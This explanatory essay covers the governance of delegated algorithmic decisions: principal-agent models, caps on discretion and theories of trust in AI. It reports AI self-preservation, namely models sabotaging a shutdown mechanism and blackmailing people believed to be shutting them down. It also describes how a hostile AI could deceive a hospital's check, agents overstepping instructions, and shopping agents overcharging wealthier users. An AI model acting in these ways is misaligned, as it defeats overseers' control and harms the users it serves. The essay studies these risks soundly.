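# The delegation problem: how to govern algorithmic systems once decisions are handed to them

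## What is the delegation problem?

The delegation problem is the question of how to govern algorithms once people have handed them tasks and decisions. An algorithm is a set of rules for solving a problem in a finite number of steps, and those discussed here are mostly applied by computers to data about people. For example, many large car insurers charge drivers with less education much higher rates, even if their driving records are perfect, because software has found a statistical correlation between schooling and accidents. Possibly nobody at the insurer decided that schooling should affect rates. D'Agostino and Durante (2018), who named the problem, give this example in *The Governance of Algorithms*, their introduction to a special issue of the journal *Philosophy & Technology*.

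They ask how people are to govern algorithmic procedures "once we delegate to them the solution of problems". They write that delegation involves trust and, drawing on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, that trust involves risk. But can one still speak of trust when the other party is a device? If so, people may actually be trusting the engineers and programmers, the technical environment as a whole, or their own capacity to detect, investigate and evaluate what the algorithms do.

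They list risks from delegation "on a systemic scale". It may freeze relationships between people, curtail their freedom and autonomy, and exclude parts of society from the labour market and from decision-making. They also foresee a gap between someone's resolve to act and the legal or moral consequences of what the machine then does, which other writers call a responsibility gap. Scale matters because it can limit people's alternatives. A driver who dislikes one insurer's program can go to another insurer, unless the other insurers' programs have all found the same correlation. The passage is a short agenda that leaves its own questions open and gives no estimate of how likely or serious the risks are.

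### The knowledge problem and the standard problem

The delegation problem is closely related to two others. In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale described a "knowledge problem", which is that outsiders often cannot see how an algorithm reaches its results or tell whether it treats people fairly. D'Agostino and Durante adopt this problem and add a "standard problem", the question of which standards to use in judging whether a problem was relevant and timely and whether the algorithm's solution is efficient and fair. They fear that automated systems absorb the norms that guide them, a process they call technological normativity, and that this makes the norms harder for the public to notice and dispute.

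The insurance case shows how the three problems differ. Suppose the insurer publishes its whole formula, so any driver can see how much schooling adds to the price. That largely solves the knowledge problem. People may still disagree about whether schooling is a fair basis for a premium, or whether accuracy in predicting claims is the right standard, which is the standard problem. Suppose they settle this too and agree that schooling should not count. The delegation problem still remains, because somebody needs the power to take schooling out of the program, the means to notice if the program starts using a stand-in for it, such as postcodes, and a duty to repay the drivers who were overcharged.

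In practice the three overlap, since nobody can correct a formula without some idea of what it does. The editors' wording also changed between Philosophy & Technology's *CFP*, the 2016 call for papers for the same issue, and the published introduction. *CFP* asked how to measure the "efficiency and the legitimacy" of solutions, while the introduction refers to efficiency and fairness. The difference matters because a premium can be fair by some agreed measure even if nobody entitled to decide ever approved the procedure that produced it. The introduction mentions legitimacy only when discussing law, where it warns that automation may gain efficacy at the expense of legitimacy.

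### What a principal can hand over

In delegation, a person or body (the principal) hands a task or decision to another party (the delegate), with some authority to act on the principal's behalf. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to AI systems fails, defines delegation as the transfer of authority to execute a task. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which is about access rights for AI systems, instead starts from contract law, where delegation means the transfer of contractual duties. A principal can transfer authority or duty without the other, and the same is true of the other things it might hand over.

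A task passes to software easily enough: the program calculates the premium and the clerk no longer does. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) objects that pressing a button resembles activation more than delegation, because delegation typically expects the receiving party to accept or acknowledge the job, and a machine cannot oppose the cycle that the button starts. This is partly a quarrel about a word. It does point to a real loss, though. A clerk who thinks an instruction unlawful can decline it, and a pricing program has no such brake. (Today's language models do decline some requests, so the contrast is less sharp for them.)

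People can also let software choose among options. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), distinguish closed delegation, in which the principal specifies every action, from open delegation, in which the principal specifies a result and leaves the means to the delegate. Open delegation always includes some searching, planning and deciding, which they call the delegate's discretion. Principals delegate openly to save effort, but often also because they lack the local and current knowledge needed to give full instructions. An insurer that tells its program to find whatever predicts claims has delegated openly, which is how the program came to use schooling as a predictor.

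It is harder to say where the authority to bind someone lies. Longin and Nguyen argue in *Delegation as a communicative act* that delegating changes what the delegate is allowed to do. A mechanic may not take a stranger's car apart, but an owner who asks for a repair also gives the mechanic permission to do so. The owner must have the power to give that permission, and this power rests on shared rules about which acts count as giving it. Software can exercise this kind of authority, but the authority still comes from the company that uses it. If an insurer's website offers a premium and a driver accepts it, the insurer has a contract. The program is not a party to that contract, and its output binds the insurer only because law and custom treat the output as the insurer's own act. A principal can also limit the authority it hands over. *Overlaying Governance* lists grants that expire at a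 set time, grants that can be passed along a chain of delegates for only a fixed number of steps, and grants that several principals must approve.

Responsibility does not leave the principal even when the delegate is a person. Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, build this into a formal system by way of an old legal maxim, that whoever acts through another has acted himself. They write T for responsibility for getting an action done and S for responsibility for a state of affairs, with a subscript for the responsible party:

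$$S_x T_y \alpha \rightarrow T_x \alpha$$

If x is responsible for y's being responsible for action α, then x is responsible for α. The system that includes this principle also holds y responsible, so when one person delegates to another, both are responsible. Holding y responsible has little effect when y is a program, because nobody can punish a program or make it pay damages with its own money, so the principal, x, is left with all the responsibility.

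How much responsibility the principal bears depends on what the principal set in motion. Norman and Reed imagine a consultant who releases a patient from a psychiatric ward, who then goes home and murders his family. They accept a rule that makes the consultant responsible for making the murder possible, which might support a charge of negligence. They advise against a stronger rule that would make the consultant responsible for the murder itself, and they doubt that legal systems generally recognise such a rule. An insurer that delegates decisions to an algorithm is in a weaker position than the consultant, because in the consultant's case another person, who is at least partly responsible, comes between the decision and the harm.

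### Weak, mild and strict delegation

Delegation also varies in how much the delegate has to know about it. The best-known scheme goes back to Castelfranchi and Falcone's *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998), which was meant for software agents that work with people and with one another. Its three degrees are weak, mild and strict. In *Delegation and mental states*, Troquard, Castelfranchi and colleagues illustrate a later version with Gabriela, who would like her flatmate to clean the bathroom. Their example can be adapted slightly to illustrate all three degrees.

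In weak delegation, a person relies on something another person already does, without asking for it. Gabriela, for example, notices that her flatmate cleans every Sunday and plans around it, though the flatmate may not know she is relying on it. Falcone and Castelfranchi say that for this to count as weak delegation, Gabriela must want the cleaning done, believe that her flatmate can and will do it in time, prefer to have it done that way, and intend not to do it herself.

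In mild delegation, Gabriela induces her flatmate to clean without asking or reaching any agreement. When the flatmate has stopped cleaning, she leaves the bucket in the hallway and mentions that guests are coming. *Delegation and mental states* (Lorini, Troquard and colleagues, including Castelfranchi, 2007) distinguishes "passive" from "active" delegation by what the principal believes. In passive delegation, Gabriela thinks it possible that the flatmate will clean regardless of what she herself does. In active delegation, she believes that the flatmate will not clean unless she steps in, and she does not believe that the bathroom will get clean without the flatmate. The paper proves that active delegation implies an intention that the other person act, and that passive delegation rules out such an intention. Active delegation is broader than mild delegation because it also covers forcing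 the flatmate to clean.

Strict delegation requires an agreement. Gabriela asks her flatmate to clean the bathroom, and the flatmate agrees. Both now know that Gabriela is relying on the flatmate, who intends to clean it for her sake and has committed to her to do it. If the bathroom is still dirty on Monday, Gabriela has a grievance, whereas under weak delegation she would only have predicted wrongly.

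Weak delegation does not depend on the delegate's mental states, and Falcone and Castelfranchi state that it can hold between an agent that thinks and one that does not. The insurer has at least this relation to its pricing program. Setting up and starting the program looks a little like mild delegation, although hints and inducements ordinarily work by influencing the delegate's reasons. Strict delegation requires belief, acceptance and commitment, and people dispute whether any software has these. The practical danger is that users may mistake a weaker kind of delegation for the strict kind. When an AI system replies "I'll take care of it", it appears to agree, and its user may then feel entitled to a performance that nobody has promised.

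Longin and Nguyen define delegation more narrowly. They object that Falcone and Castelfranchi leave its communicative side implicit, and they hold that reliance is part of delegation but not enough on its own. By their definition, Gabriela's Sunday forecast would not count, and much of what people call delegation to algorithms would be only reliance. The broader definition is better for questions of governance, because the driver pays the same premium under either one.

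### The human in, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers often describe control over a delegate by where a human stands relative to the "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data, decides and acts. A human is in the loop if the system cannot act until that person approves, and on the loop if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can step in. Humans are out of the loop if the system acts and nobody is in a position to intervene before the action takes effect. For example, an underwriter who approves every premium is in the loop, while one who watches the day's premiums on a screen and can suspend the program is on the loop. If the program issues quotes around the clock and somebody looks at them once a year, humans are out of the loop.

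These labels are useful but rather crude. Katzenbach and Ulbricht, in *Algorithmic governance* (2019), reject the simple split between in and out of the loop because it doesn't reflect the ways people work with machines. They point out that organisations and social norms constrain human agency too. For example, an underwriter who has only a few seconds for each quote and whose manager dislikes delays is formally in the loop but has little control over the decision.

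A more useful question may be who checks the result. Falcone and Castelfranchi list four possibilities: the principal can check it, have the delegate check it, have a third party check it, or leave it unchecked. A company can have a human approve each action without anyone checking whether the actions worked. Their later paper, *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent* (2001), treats control as one of four factors in a delegate's autonomy, along with how open the task is, how far the delegate may renegotiate the terms, and how strong the delegation is.

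People can also decide in advance. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) observes that institutions already delegate by ratifying rules instead of individual actions, and proposes the same for AI agents. The system would act alone within a set of authorised actions, ask at the boundary, and either escalate or abstain outside it. Where the system can only estimate whether an action is authorised, the required probability would rise with the severity of the action. A person would then be in the loop for the rule but out of it for most cases, an arrangement that none of the usual three labels describes.

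### Governance by algorithms and governance of algorithms

"Governance" has two meanings here. Governance by algorithms means that software orders people's behaviour. Katzenbach and Ulbricht define governance as coordination between actors on the basis of rules, and stress that it need not be intentional. The pricing program governs in this sense even if its makers wanted only accurate predictions. D'Agostino and Durante expect people to adapt by conforming to the output they anticipate, "with serious distortive effects". Governance of algorithms means the laws, audits, company rules and technical limits through which people control the software. The delegation problem concerns governance of algorithms, and it is pressing largely because algorithms also govern people. Gritsenko, Markham and colleagues (2022) argue in *Algorithms, contexts, governance* that algorithms that govern need governance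 themselves, and that what they do depends heavily on the setting in which people use them.

Katzenbach and Ulbricht also argue that writing a norm into code can expose it rather than hide it, because somebody has to state assumptions that an official might have applied for years without saying so. They cite systems in Austria and Poland that scored unemployed people's risk of staying out of work. The systems became controversial, and public interest led researchers and campaigners to ask what went into the scores and which values lay behind them. This works only if someone discloses the code, so the insured driver, who sees only a price, does not benefit.

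### From scores to agents

The algorithmic systems that D'Agostino and Durante had in mind in 2018 mostly sorted, scored, ranked and predicted. Their special issue covered search rankings, data analysis in law, and forecasting. In the same issue, the philosopher John Danaher examined personal AI assistants and found no general and conclusive objection to using them.

Since then the assistant has become the central case. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and taking actions; *Babysitting AI Agents* gives Anthropic's Claude Cowork as an example. Older automated systems followed a predefined workflow with a fixed set of actions, whereas agents interpret vague and incomplete instructions in ordinary language and so have more discretion over how to carry out the task. This is open delegation in Falcone and Castelfranchi's sense, on a scale that was hypothetical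 when they wrote. They had already recognized that the better a delegate is at solving problems and choosing between alternatives, the less passively it obeys, and the more likely the result is to differ from what the principal expected.

Falcone and Castelfranchi classified the ways a willing delegate can depart from its instructions without being disloyal. Suppose a car owner tells an agent to renew the insurance. An agent that just renews it gives literal help. An agent that also adds breakdown cover gives "overhelp". If it gets the same cover by switching to another insurer, it gives "critical help", which achieves the result by a different route. In "hyper-critical help", the agent drops the task to serve an interest the owner had not considered, such as by letting the policy lapse because it works out that the owner hardly drives. The owner might welcome some of these departures.

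An artificial agent can also change after a task is delegated to it, as *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) notes in comparing AI delegation with the economic theory of principals and agents. An owner who was content with last year's insurance renewal may be instructing a rather different system this year. An agent's mistakes can also take effect sooner. A wrong score can sit in a file until somebody questions it, but an agent that lets a policy lapse leaves the owner uninsured before anyone looks.

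## When does delegating pay, and why is the delegate hard to check?

Delegating pays when the delegate's knowledge or speed is worth more to the principal than what the principal loses because the delegate chooses differently. Economists and political scientists study this trade-off as principal-agent theory. (Their "agent" is any delegate, human or not, and need not be an AI agent.)

### Why a principal cannot check everything

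A car owner who hires a mechanic faces most of the difficulties that the theory describes. Dowding and Taylor (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust* that the mechanic may lack the skill for a particular engine (hidden ability), spend the afternoon on social media (hidden effort), or do unnecessary work to raise the bill (diverging interests).

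The economist Kenneth Arrow (1984) explains in *The Economics of Agency* that the owner often cannot judge the mechanic by the result, because the result depends partly on chance. A careful repair can fail and a careless one can hold. Arrow calls this a problem of hidden action. In a problem of hidden information, the owner sees what the mechanic did, such as replacing the fuel pump, but cannot tell whether the pump needed replacing. Much delegation to software has this second problem. A traveller can see which flight an AI agent booked, but not whether it was the best one on offer.

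More monitoring helps only up to a point. Arrow observed in 1968 (quoted in Dowding and Taylor) that a principal picks a delegate for specialised knowledge and so "can never hope completely to check the agent's performance". Even a skilled engineer has to rely on the mechanic unless she looks under the hood herself, and by then she might as well do the repair. A principal who could check everything would have little reason to delegate. The argument is weaker for tasks where checking an answer takes much less work than finding it, such as solving a crossword.

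*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Michael Jensen and William Meckling's classic 1976 account of delegation costs to AI agents. As the paper describes it, the principal spends money on monitoring, the delegate spends money on "bonding" (a mechanic might pay for a guarantee, for instance), and some "residual loss" remains because the delegate's decisions still differ from the principal's. Delegating pays if the benefits exceed the sum of these agency costs.

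People limit the drawbacks of delegating in ways that the theory captures poorly. Arrow notes that doctors' fees do not depend on whether the patient recovers, although the theory suggests they should. Instead, much of the restraint on doctors comes from professional ethics, formal punishments and reputation. A program has no professional conscience and no career to lose, so these pressures can affect only the people who make or use it.

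### What changes when the delegate is an algorithm

Dowding and Taylor assume that an algorithm pursues an objective but is neither lazy nor greedy. It can still do something like shirking, because its representation of what the user wants is never quite right. They imagine a viewer who likes exciting action films. The recommendation program may find that pictures of flames, smoke or damaged buildings predict this viewer's choices better than genre does. With the usual catalogue, its recommendations match what the viewer wants. Once the catalogue grows, it may start recommending documentaries about volcanoes. The information about why the program chooses as it does is missing, whereas a dishonest mechanic has the information and withholds it from the customer.

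There is usually also a company between the user and the algorithm, which makes the algorithm a "double agent" that serves both. An online shop, for example, may use its algorithm to steer customers towards products with higher markups. But the company does not fully control the algorithm either, and some of the algorithm's errors will hurt the company. So when a recommendation is bad, the customer cannot easily tell whether the company designed the algorithm to make it or the algorithm made an error.

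In this account, only the company can take advantage of the user's ignorance, because the algorithm cannot form or conceal preferences of its own. That assumption was reasonable for film recommendations, but it doesn't fit every AI agent. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. With systems like these, the principal may face hidden action in much the traditional sense, but cannot dock the delegate's pay.

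### What opacity does to monitoring

A system is opaque when the people who depend on it cannot see or understand how it works. In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the scale and strangeness of the algorithms. Dowding and Taylor use her distinction to ask what a principal can still monitor.

Companies keep algorithms secret from competitors and customers, sometimes for good reason. For example, spammers could evade a spam filter if its rules were public. Users can then monitor only the results. But secrecy is the easiest kind of opacity to fix, because a company can show its code and data to an auditor or regulator without publishing them. If the program is simple enough, disclosure can make it easier to check than a person such as a mechanic, whose thinking nobody can inspect directly.

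Disclosing a system's code does not give users the technical knowledge to understand it. A driver who receives the full code of an insurer's pricing program will probably not be able to read it and will have to rely on an expert. That expert is another delegate whom the driver cannot fully check, which is partly why Dowding and Taylor rely on institutions such as certification bodies rather than on each user's vigilance.

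Even experts struggle to understand systems that are very large and work in unfamiliar ways. Dowding and Taylor give the example of a version of ChatGPT that performed some 175 billion calculations to choose each word. An engineer could in principle follow every calculation, but that would mean redoing the machine's work. The patterns the system uses may also match no human concept. A principal can question a human delegate and try to follow the reasoning. A language model will also respond when asked for its reasons, but the response is another output of the same system and may not describe how the system reached its first answer.

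Users can then monitor the system only by its outcomes. They can tell that it makes their lives easier, but not whether it could do more for them or how far the company is exploiting them. Engineers can build simpler models that experts can read, reverse-engineer complex ones, or generate explanations after the fact. Dowding and Taylor expect each of these to lower agency costs, but simpler models are sometimes less accurate, and explanations cost money and leave things out.

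### The standard model, with numbers

A principal who cannot check the delegate's reasons can still restrict its choices. A standard economic model of how much to restrict them goes back to Bengt Holmström's work in the 1970s. Suppose a car owner has to decide how much insurance cover to buy, on a scale from 0, the legal minimum, to 1, the most that any driver could need. The right amount, θ, depends on facts the owner does not know, and every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. If the owner buys the amount a, the error is a − θ and the loss is (a − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

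An owner who decides alone does best to buy 0.5, the average. The expected loss is

$$\int_0^1 (0.5-\theta)^2\,d\theta = \frac{1}{12} \approx 0.083$$

Suppose an AI agent can observe θ but is biased towards buying too much cover, perhaps because its maker earns a commission. It always buys θ + 0.2, even when that is above 1. The error is always 0.2, so the loss is 0.2² = 0.04, less than half the loss from deciding alone. With a bias of b, the loss is b², so full delegation beats deciding alone as long as b is below the square root of 1/12, or about 0.29.

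The owner can do better still by forbidding the agent to buy more than some amount c. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, give a condition for the best cap: it equals the average right amount in the cases where the cap binds. With a bias of 0.2, the cap binds when θ is above c − 0.2. The average of θ between c − 0.2 and 1 is (c + 0.8)/2, and this equals c when c is 0.8. The agent then buys θ + 0.2 if θ is below 0.6, and buys 0.8 otherwise. The loss is

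$$\int_0^{0.6} 0.2^2\,d\theta + \int_{0.6}^{1} (0.8-\theta)^2\,d\theta \approx 0.024 + 0.005 = 0.029$$

The cap reduces the loss by more than a quarter. It also never leaves this owner worse off than full delegation would. When the cap binds, the right amount is between 0.6 and 1, so a purchase of 0.8 is at most 0.2 away from it and usually closer.

The owner can enforce the cap without knowing θ or understanding how the agent works, because the owner only has to see whether a purchase exceeds 0.8. Owners can therefore use such limits even when a system is too complex for anyone to follow, provided that something actually stops a purchase above the cap.

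Ball and Gao credit Holmström with proving that a single range of permitted actions is the best arrangement in this setting. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show that such a range remains best under more general conditions if the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. A more biased delegate should get less discretion. In the insurance example, the best cap is 1 − b, so at a bias of 0.5 the cap is 0.5, and the owner does no better by delegating than by deciding alone.

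The calculation changes if the owner is unsure of the bias. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it is really 0.7. Full delegation then has an expected loss of

$$0.9 \times 0.2^2 + 0.1 \times 0.7^2 = 0.036 + 0.049 = 0.085$$

which is slightly worse than deciding alone. (The exact tipping point is a chance of about 9.6%.) Under the cap of 0.8, an agent with a bias of 0.7 buys what it wants only when θ is below 0.1, and its expected loss is 0.166 instead of 0.49. Capped delegation therefore costs 0.9 × 0.029 + 0.1 × 0.166, or about 0.043. The best cap for an owner with this doubt is a little lower, at about 0.71.

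| Arrangement | Loss if bias is 0.2 | Loss if bias is 0.7 | Expected loss with a 10% chance of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner decides alone | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Full delegation | 0.040 | 0.490 | 0.085 |
| Delegation capped at 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.166 | 0.043 |
| Delegation capped at 0.71 | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.041 |

So a limit can beat both refusing to delegate and delegating fully, and it helps more when the owner is unsure of the delegate's bias. The cap of 0.8 reduces the owner's loss by only about 0.011 if the bias is certainly 0.2, but by about 0.042 if there is a 10% chance of the larger bias. Delegating under that cap remains better than deciding alone until that chance reaches about 40%.

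Shopping agents provide a rough real-world counterpart. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI models by giving them access to the profiles and emails of invented users and asking them to recommend flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. Eight systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users who had made the same request. Asking for the cheapest option did not always help. Given that instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, while the gap for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 was about $20. A numerical price limit brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This suggests that a numerical limit can restrain a delegate that interprets words too freely, but the models may still have been taking wealth into account, since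 any tight limit leaves less room for a gap.

### Could the owner just ask for advice?

The owner could instead ask the agent what to buy and then make the decision. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) finds that delegating is better than this as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. An agent that expects the owner to discount its advice has a reason to exaggerate, so the advice is less informative. Dessein also finds that keeping a right of veto typically leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Dowding and Taylor cite an experiment in which letting people overrule a machine that detected deceptive statements made the results less accurate, though for a different reason.

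These results do not always apply to software. If a program always recommends exactly 0.2 too much and does not react to what the owner does, the owner can subtract 0.2 from each recommendation and lose nothing. The case for a cap holds only if the owner cannot make this correction, either because the delegate (or the company behind it) would adjust, or because the owner does not know the bias that precisely. The second reason is probably more common with AI. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, object that classic models assume the principal knows the delegate's bias, which they consider unrealistic for AI systems.

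### When the delegate's alignment is unknown

Herrmann and colleagues ask when a principal should delegate to an AI despite being unsure of both its values and its competence. They prove that a principal willing to delegate every possible decision must regard the AI as almost perfectly aligned. Delegating only particular kinds of decision requires much less alignment, and people do it all the time. For example, they delegate to financial advisers even though they would rather not pay the advisers' fees.

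In one of their examples, an overcautious forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain when rain is certain and 40% when it is impossible. A principal who has no idea whether it will rain is offered a ticket that pays $1 if it does. Whatever the ticket costs, letting the forecaster decide whether to buy it is never worse than deciding alone. Yet the principal would sometimes disagree with the forecaster's decision. At 90 cents the forecaster always declines, but anyone who knew that its 60% meant certain rain would buy on hearing that forecast. The principal can accept such disagreements if the delegation covers only bets on rain.

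*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies how a principal can limit the damage from an AI that might be hostile. Its example is a hospital that decides which patients should have a risky treatment. A correct treatment is worth 1, a mistaken one −1, and no treatment 0. The hospital knows that 30% of patients need the treatment but not which ones. It can give an AI some further patient attributes, and the AI reports how need varies with them. The hospital then treats every group in which, according to the report, at least half of the patients need the treatment. It can check that the report agrees with the overall figure of 30%, but a hostile AI can lie in ways that pass this check.

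Fudenberg and Liang show that the hospital can control the harm by limiting the share of patients that the attributes single out. If it will accept mistreating at most 10% of patients, it should supply attributes that single out no more than 10%. An aligned AI can at best get all of those patients treated correctly, and a hostile one can at worst get all of them treated wrongly. Neither can get the remaining 90% treated, because at least half of them, or 45% of all patients, would have to need the treatment, and the hospital knows that only 30% do.

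This safeguard is weaker when the share of patients who need treatment is closer to half. Suppose that 40% of patients need treatment, and that these are exactly the patients with a certain attribute. A hostile AI can report that nobody with the attribute needs treatment and that two thirds of the other 60% do. The report passes the check because two thirds of 60% is 40%, and the hospital treats 60% of its patients, none of whom need it. A hospital that puts more weight on the worst case than on the best should give the AI no extra information. The worst case combines a malicious AI that knows everything with the most unfavourable facts. Most real systems are probably less hostile and less well informed.

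In a further variant, the principal cannot say how likely different circumstances are. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that such a principal wants to minimise the largest expected loss in any circumstance. Among fixed rules, the principal then chooses full delegation if the bias is at most 0.5 and no delegation if it is larger. The cap of 0.8 in the insurance example brings no benefit by this standard, because the worst error is 0.2 with or without it. Choosing the limits at random can do better. With a bias of 0.5, the principal could fix the action at 0.25 with a probability of one third and otherwise let the delegate choose anything from 0.5 to 1, which would lower the worst expected loss from 0.25 to about 0.19.

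Few institutions would want to decide a delegate's powers by lot, but the best rule that He and colleagues find has a more familiar feature: a default action with a gap above it. The delegate may not choose a slightly larger action, so it departs from the default only when the case for a much larger one is strong. They compare the rule to a dean who lets a department make a standard salary offer and approves a much higher range for an exceptional candidate.

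### Unclear aims and other people's losses

In these models, the principal's aims are settled even when the facts are uncertain. If a car owner has not decided how much peace of mind is worth, there is no right amount of insurance cover for the agent to find. Even a principal with clear aims can rarely write them down completely. Hadfield and Koh compare this to contracts, which never foresee every situation, and conclude that although AI agents optimise, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats a poorly or incompletely defined objective as the standard case of misaligned AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that is told to resolve customers' requests quickly and closes them unresolved. Capping how many requests it may close each day would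 slow it down without making it solve any.

The models also include only the principal's losses. Dowding and Taylor call harms to an algorithm's users "algorithmic internalities" and harms to people who had no say in its use "algorithmic externalities". An example of an externality is a police force relying on biased crime data, where the people it targets suffer most of the harm. Dowding and Taylor analyze only internalities. An insurer's pricing program can cause both kinds of harm. If it misjudges risks, the insurer loses money and has a reason to restrict it. But when the program overcharges drivers who have no better offer, the insurer profits, so delegating looks worthwhile by its own accounts.

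Arrow extends the theory to such cases by treating whoever causes the damage as the agent and whoever suffers it as the principal. A careless driver is then the agent of the person he hits, and a polluter is the agent of society. Arrow concedes that this is an odd use of language. This extension identifies whose losses should count, but the overcharged drivers never chose the program and cannot cap its prices, so a legislature, regulator or court would have to do it for them.

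## Can an algorithm be trusted, or only relied on?

Limits and checks never cover everything a delegate does, so the principal has to depend on it for the rest. When the delegate is a person, people often call this dependence trust. D'Agostino and Durante ask whether the word still makes sense for a device. The answer depends on what trust is, which sociologists and philosophers disagree about.

An example can help compare their accounts. A driver is using a navigation app to get to the airport. It directs her off the motorway onto a back road that should save ten minutes, but the road is closed and she misses her flight. Did she trust the app, or only rely on it?

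### Trust and confidence

Luhmann (2000), in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, distinguishes trust from confidence by whether a person considers alternatives. People who leave home every morning without a weapon are confident that nobody will attack them. They neglect the possibility because it is remote and because they would not know what else to do. Trust involves a choice. Parents who hire a babysitter could stay home instead, and they go out knowing that the evening may end badly. If it does, they may regret their decision, whereas people who were merely confident blame something outside themselves.

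By this test, the driver trusted the app if she considered staying on the motorway but took the back road anyway. If she followed the directions out of habit, without considering another route, she was only confident. Luhmann observes that confidence can turn into trust once people see that they could avoid the relationship, and that trust can revert to confidence when they conclude that their choices make no difference. Couriers whose employers insist on the app have little room for trust in this sense, as do drivers who cannot find an insurer that doesn't use a pricing program. Luhmann expects people to feel alienated when they lack confidence in a system they cannot avoid.

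The distinction depends on how a person sees the situation and hardly at all on what the other party is like, so it is easy to apply to software, although Luhmann presumably had people in mind when he wrote of disappointment by "the action of others". His further condition, that trust is possible only where the potential damage exceeds the advantage, is more doubtful. He holds that the decision would otherwise be a matter of calculation, but people can calculate with large losses too. If a missed flight costs the driver $300 and she puts the chance of a closed road at 1%, the shortcut costs her $3 on average, which she may think is worth paying to save ten minutes. Frederiksen's interview study, *Trust in the face of uncertainty*, questions the link between trust and risk more generally. It found that the two are better understood as different ways of handling uncertainty than as parts of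 one decision. If so, a driver who is working out the odds may not be trusting at all.

### Betrayed, let down or disappointed

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier defines trust as reliance on people's goodwill, as distinct from reliance on their habits or fears. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had overslept, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. After someone has poisoned food in a shop, customers may count on new security guards to frighten off poisoners. They are then relying on their fellow shoppers' fear instead of their goodwill.

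Baier writes that those who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Many writers simplify this to the claim that broken trust is betrayal and failed reliance is only disappointment. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* emphasizes being let down. A stranger who gives someone the wrong time has let that person down but has hardly betrayed them. The paper reserves betrayal for relationships that require loyalty, and defines trust as making oneself reliant on someone within a joint enterprise.

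Baier thinks people trust strangers to direct them properly or to admit that they do not know the way. On this view, a passer-by who invented a route would have let the driver down. The app has no goodwill, so it could only disappoint her, though she may still have trusted the company that makes it. The joint-enterprise definition leads to the same conclusion, unless driving with an app counts as a collaboration.

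Another part of Baier's account fits software better. She describes trust as putting something in another's care and giving them some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple acts in an untrustworthy way, even with kind intentions, because the parents did not hand over that decision. An AI agent that adds breakdown cover nobody asked for oversteps in the same way, whether or not it can have good intentions.

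### The case against trusting AI

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that nobody should speak of trusting AI at all. It criticizes the European Commission's High-level Expert Group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines called for "trustworthy AI" and applied the term to the technology itself as well as to the people behind it.

Ryan considers three accounts of trust. In all of them, the person who trusts has confidence in the other party, thinks it competent and is vulnerable to what it does. Ryan accepts that people can stand in this relation to AI. The accounts differ over motives:

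- The rational account ignores motives and treats trust as a prediction.
- The affective account requires goodwill, so the other party must be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it.
- The normative account requires a party that can understand what it ought to do and deserve blame for failing to do it.

Ryan argues that software fails the affective account of trust because it feels nothing, and the normative account because it cannot be morally responsible. It satisfies the rational account, but Ryan denies that this account describes trust. Ryan borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter about a sexist employer who treats women well only because he fears legal penalties. His employees can predict his behaviour, but it would be odd to say that they trust him.

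If Ryan is right, talk of trusting AI is a category mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust allows for a similar view, noting that trust may be unwarranted because the conditions for it do not exist, whether or not trusting is dangerous. Ryan grants that people can have a trusting attitude towards AI but calls it misplaced, so the dispute is more about whether drivers should trust their apps than whether they do.

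The weakest step in Ryan's argument is the dismissal of the rational account. Potter's example of the employer shows that trust between people involves more than prediction, but trust in machines might be simpler. Ryan also objects that the rational account leaves no room for betrayal. Its defenders never agreed that trust requires the possibility of betrayal, and the example of the stranger who gives the wrong time suggests that it does not. Ryan discusses a robot chauffeur, imagined by the philosopher Herman Tavani, that refuses to run a red light when Tavani's wife urgently needs a hospital. Tavani feels let down, though not betrayed. Ryan classes this as disappointment, but Baier counts feeling let down as a sign of trust.

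Ryan limits the claim about feelings to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and describes their emotional reactions as programmed in advance. That account suits a navigation app but fits today's language models less well, because they handle a wide range of tasks and learn their responses in training. Still, a model's having learned to express concern is not evidence that it feels concern.

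### Trust as assessed performance

*Modelling trust in artificial agents* (Taddeo, 2010) gives an account of trust that does not depend on psychology. It covers "e-trust", or trust in digital settings, among the artificial agents of a distributed system. Taddeo starts from an ideal rational agent that has a goal and can choose the best way to reach it. This agent trusts others based on its assessment of how well they perform. For example, a navigation program that receives traffic reports from several sources could score each source by how often its reports prove correct, and stop double-checking the ones with good scores.

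*The case for e-trust* similarly describes trust as a decision to depend on another agent's foreseeable behaviour, and counts satnav systems as artificial agents. By that definition, the airport driver could well have trusted her app.

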